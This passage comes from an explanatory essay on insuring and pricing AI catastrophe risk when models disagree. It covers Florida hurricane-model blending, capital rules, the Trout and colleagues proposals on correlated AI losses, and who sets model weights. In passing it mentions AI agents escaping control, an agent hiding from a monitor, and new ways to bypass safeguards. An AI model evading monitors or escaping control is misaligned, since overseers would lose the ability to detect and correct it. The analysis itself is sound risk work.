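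A straight average gives the insurer no weights to adjust, which is an advantage for a regulator regardless of the average's accuracy. According to Mao, the rating agency A.M. Best also starts from a straight average but accepts other weights if an insurer has better information and can explain its choice.

### Pricing when the models disagree

Blending turns several estimates into one and then treats the result as if nobody had disagreed. Dietz and Niehörster consider an insurer that cares about the disagreement itself. It charges

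premium = expected loss + cost of capital × capital held

The expected loss is the average across models. The capital has to cover a 1-in-200-year loss, and the insurer sets it at

α × highest estimate of that loss + (1 − α) × lowest estimate

where α runs from 0 to 1 and measures the insurer's dislike of disagreement. It has nothing to do with how likely each model is to be right.

They applied this to about five million Florida homes, using 15 models of hurricane activity and a 10% cost of capital. The premium is $11.3 billion with α at 0.5, including $3.8 billion of expected loss, and $13.6 billion with α at 1. Blending the models with equal weights gives lower premiums. To reach $11.3 billion, an insurer would have to add at least 15% to the premium from frequency blending, or at least 8% to the premium from severity blending. An insurer that consults 15 models may therefore think it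 is being careful even though its premium barely reflects their disagreement.

The rule's weakness is that the capital depends only on the two extreme models. In the Florida case, the most pessimistic model was an outlier, and removing it lowers the premium at α = 0.5 from $11.3 billion to $10.1 billion. The effect could be much larger with models of AI catastrophe. The midpoint between Low and High is 0.26 catastrophes a year, nearly three times the linear average, and anyone could raise it by adding a more pessimistic model.

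### Proposals for correlated AI losses

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent plan for insuring AI. Trout and colleagues are particularly worried about accumulation risk, the risk that many customers suffer losses together, as could happen with the faulty update that Xu and colleagues considered. Three companies supply the AI models behind more than 80% of deployments, and three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing services that AI agents run on. A new way to bypass safeguards could affect every developer's systems at once, and a court ruling could make thousands of companies liable on the same day. Agents from different companies could also set off a chain reaction, as trading algorithms have done in flash crashes.

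Trout and colleagues want modelling firms and public authorities to develop formal catastrophe scenarios. Each scenario should define the event, explain how losses would spread, and estimate the probable maximum loss, the 1-in-100 or 1-in-250-year loss and the capital it would consume. They also want insurers to track what share of deployed agents depend on the same AI models, cloud companies and software tools. This tracking would be useful because insurers can measure concentration now, without waiting for a disaster. If two scenario models differ only in how many customers a failure would reach, the data could settle much of the disagreement.

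The 1-in-250-year loss is harder to estimate. A scenario can describe what would happen after a faulty update, but its place on a loss curve depends on how often such updates occur. Florida's hurricane modellers had more than a century of storm records, and their estimates still differed by almost a factor of three. Trout and colleagues point out that nuclear insurers rated accident risk well by the 1970s despite having very little data, and credit the insurers' engineers and on-site inspections. AI insurers could copy the inspections, although AI systems, unlike reactors, change every few months.

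For now, insurers avoid most of the problem by excluding failures of the large AI providers and limiting policies to tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues think coverage in the billions is achievable by 2030 if the industry cooperates. For the most extreme risks, including loss of control, they suggest catastrophe bonds, government backstops and possibly a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers.

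### Deciding without a single number

An analyst can report the range of estimates that different defensible weights produce, instead of a single estimate. Take again the three people who each began with 90% on a favourite model, and suppose that a safeguard would halve the rate of catastrophes and that each catastrophe costs $1 billion.

| Favourite model | Rate after four quiet years | Value of the safeguard | Rate after ten quiet years |
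|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.03 | $13 million a year | 0.02 |
| Middle | 0.10 | $49 million a year | 0.09 |
| High | 0.32 | $162 million a year | 0.09 |

If the safeguard costs $10 million a year, all three should buy it, so their disagreement about weights doesn't affect the decision. If it costs $100 million, only the person who favours High should buy it. The range therefore shows whether a decision depends on the weights, which a single estimate of 0.089 would not. The last column shows how much the range would narrow with six more years of evidence, though a decision about current AI systems can rarely wait that long.

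A regulator could instead act on the worst credible model and plan for High's 0.5 catastrophes a year. Jackson and colleagues think setting risk thresholds may require conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates, whereas a lower bound may be enough for prioritising safeguards. They also warn that many current methods cover only some of the ways things could go wrong, and so may underestimate the total risk.

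Deciding which models count as credible is difficult. If the regulator ignores any model with less than 5% of the weight, High still counts after five quiet years, when it has 5.2%, but not after six, when it has 3.4%. The planning rate would then drop from 0.5 to 0.1, although the evidence had barely changed. A lower cut-off would only postpone the drop. The approach makes most sense where preparing for the worst is a small burden compared with the harm of being unprepared, as it may be with a plan for shutting down escaped agents.

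A third option is to look for measures that are better than the alternatives under every model. The escalation probability is 50 times higher in Fragile than in Robust, but in both models, halving it prevents more catastrophes than cutting the number of precursors by a third. A developer that can afford only one of these improvements can therefore choose between them without weighting the models. It still needs the weights to decide how much to spend, because halving the escalation probability is worth $5 million a year under Robust and $250 million under Fragile.

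Guy Carpenter recommends a similar check for insurers, which is to test whether a reinsurance programme would still look sensible if the model results were different. Such checks are probably the best use of a set of poorly tested models. They can fail if all the models share a mistaken assumption, for example that a monitor will notice an agent that is trying to hide.

### Who sets the weights

Small changes to the weights or to the list of models can change the result a lot, and whoever makes these choices is likely to have an interest in the result. Leaving High off the list lowers the linear average from 0.089 to 0.054 catastrophes a year, and leaving Low off raises it to 0.17.

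| Party | Possible gain from a low figure | Possible gain from a high figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Cheaper insurance and fewer obligations | Rules that smaller rivals struggle to meet |
| Insurer | More customers and less capital to hold | Higher premiums |
| Regulator | Less conflict with industry | Wider powers and less blame after a disaster |
| Safety researcher | Credibility with sceptics | Attention and funding |

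Most of these motives are conjecture, but the insurance industry has had to guard against some of them. Mao reports that the rating agency S&P prefers catastrophe bonds to use at least two of the three big vendors' models, partly to prevent "model shopping", in which risk managers pick the model that gives the result they want. With the Florida estimates, a manager who picked the lowest figure instead of the highest could report a 64% smaller loss. Florida's legislature, which has to consider homeowners as well as insurers, wants rates to be neither excessive nor inadequate, according to the Florida Senate's text.

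Experts who propose rules for AI insurance have interests too. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and the other contributors include people from insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI. That breadth gives some protection against a one-sided result, but all of these organisations would benefit from a large AI insurance market.

A commission like Florida's could help by deciding which AI catastrophe models are acceptable before anyone calculates the weights. It could also fix the weighting rule in advance, count near-identical models as one, and publish how the estimate changes when each model is left out. This would make it harder for developers and insurers to pick a convenient figure, but it would give them more reason to lobby the commission about which models to accept.

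Developers would also still control much of the evidence. A developer that conceals its incidents shifts weight towards models that predict few incidents, without having to argue about the weights. Trout and colleagues doubt that voluntary schemes will persuade developers to share near misses that could hurt their reputations, and cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information. They therefore want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents.
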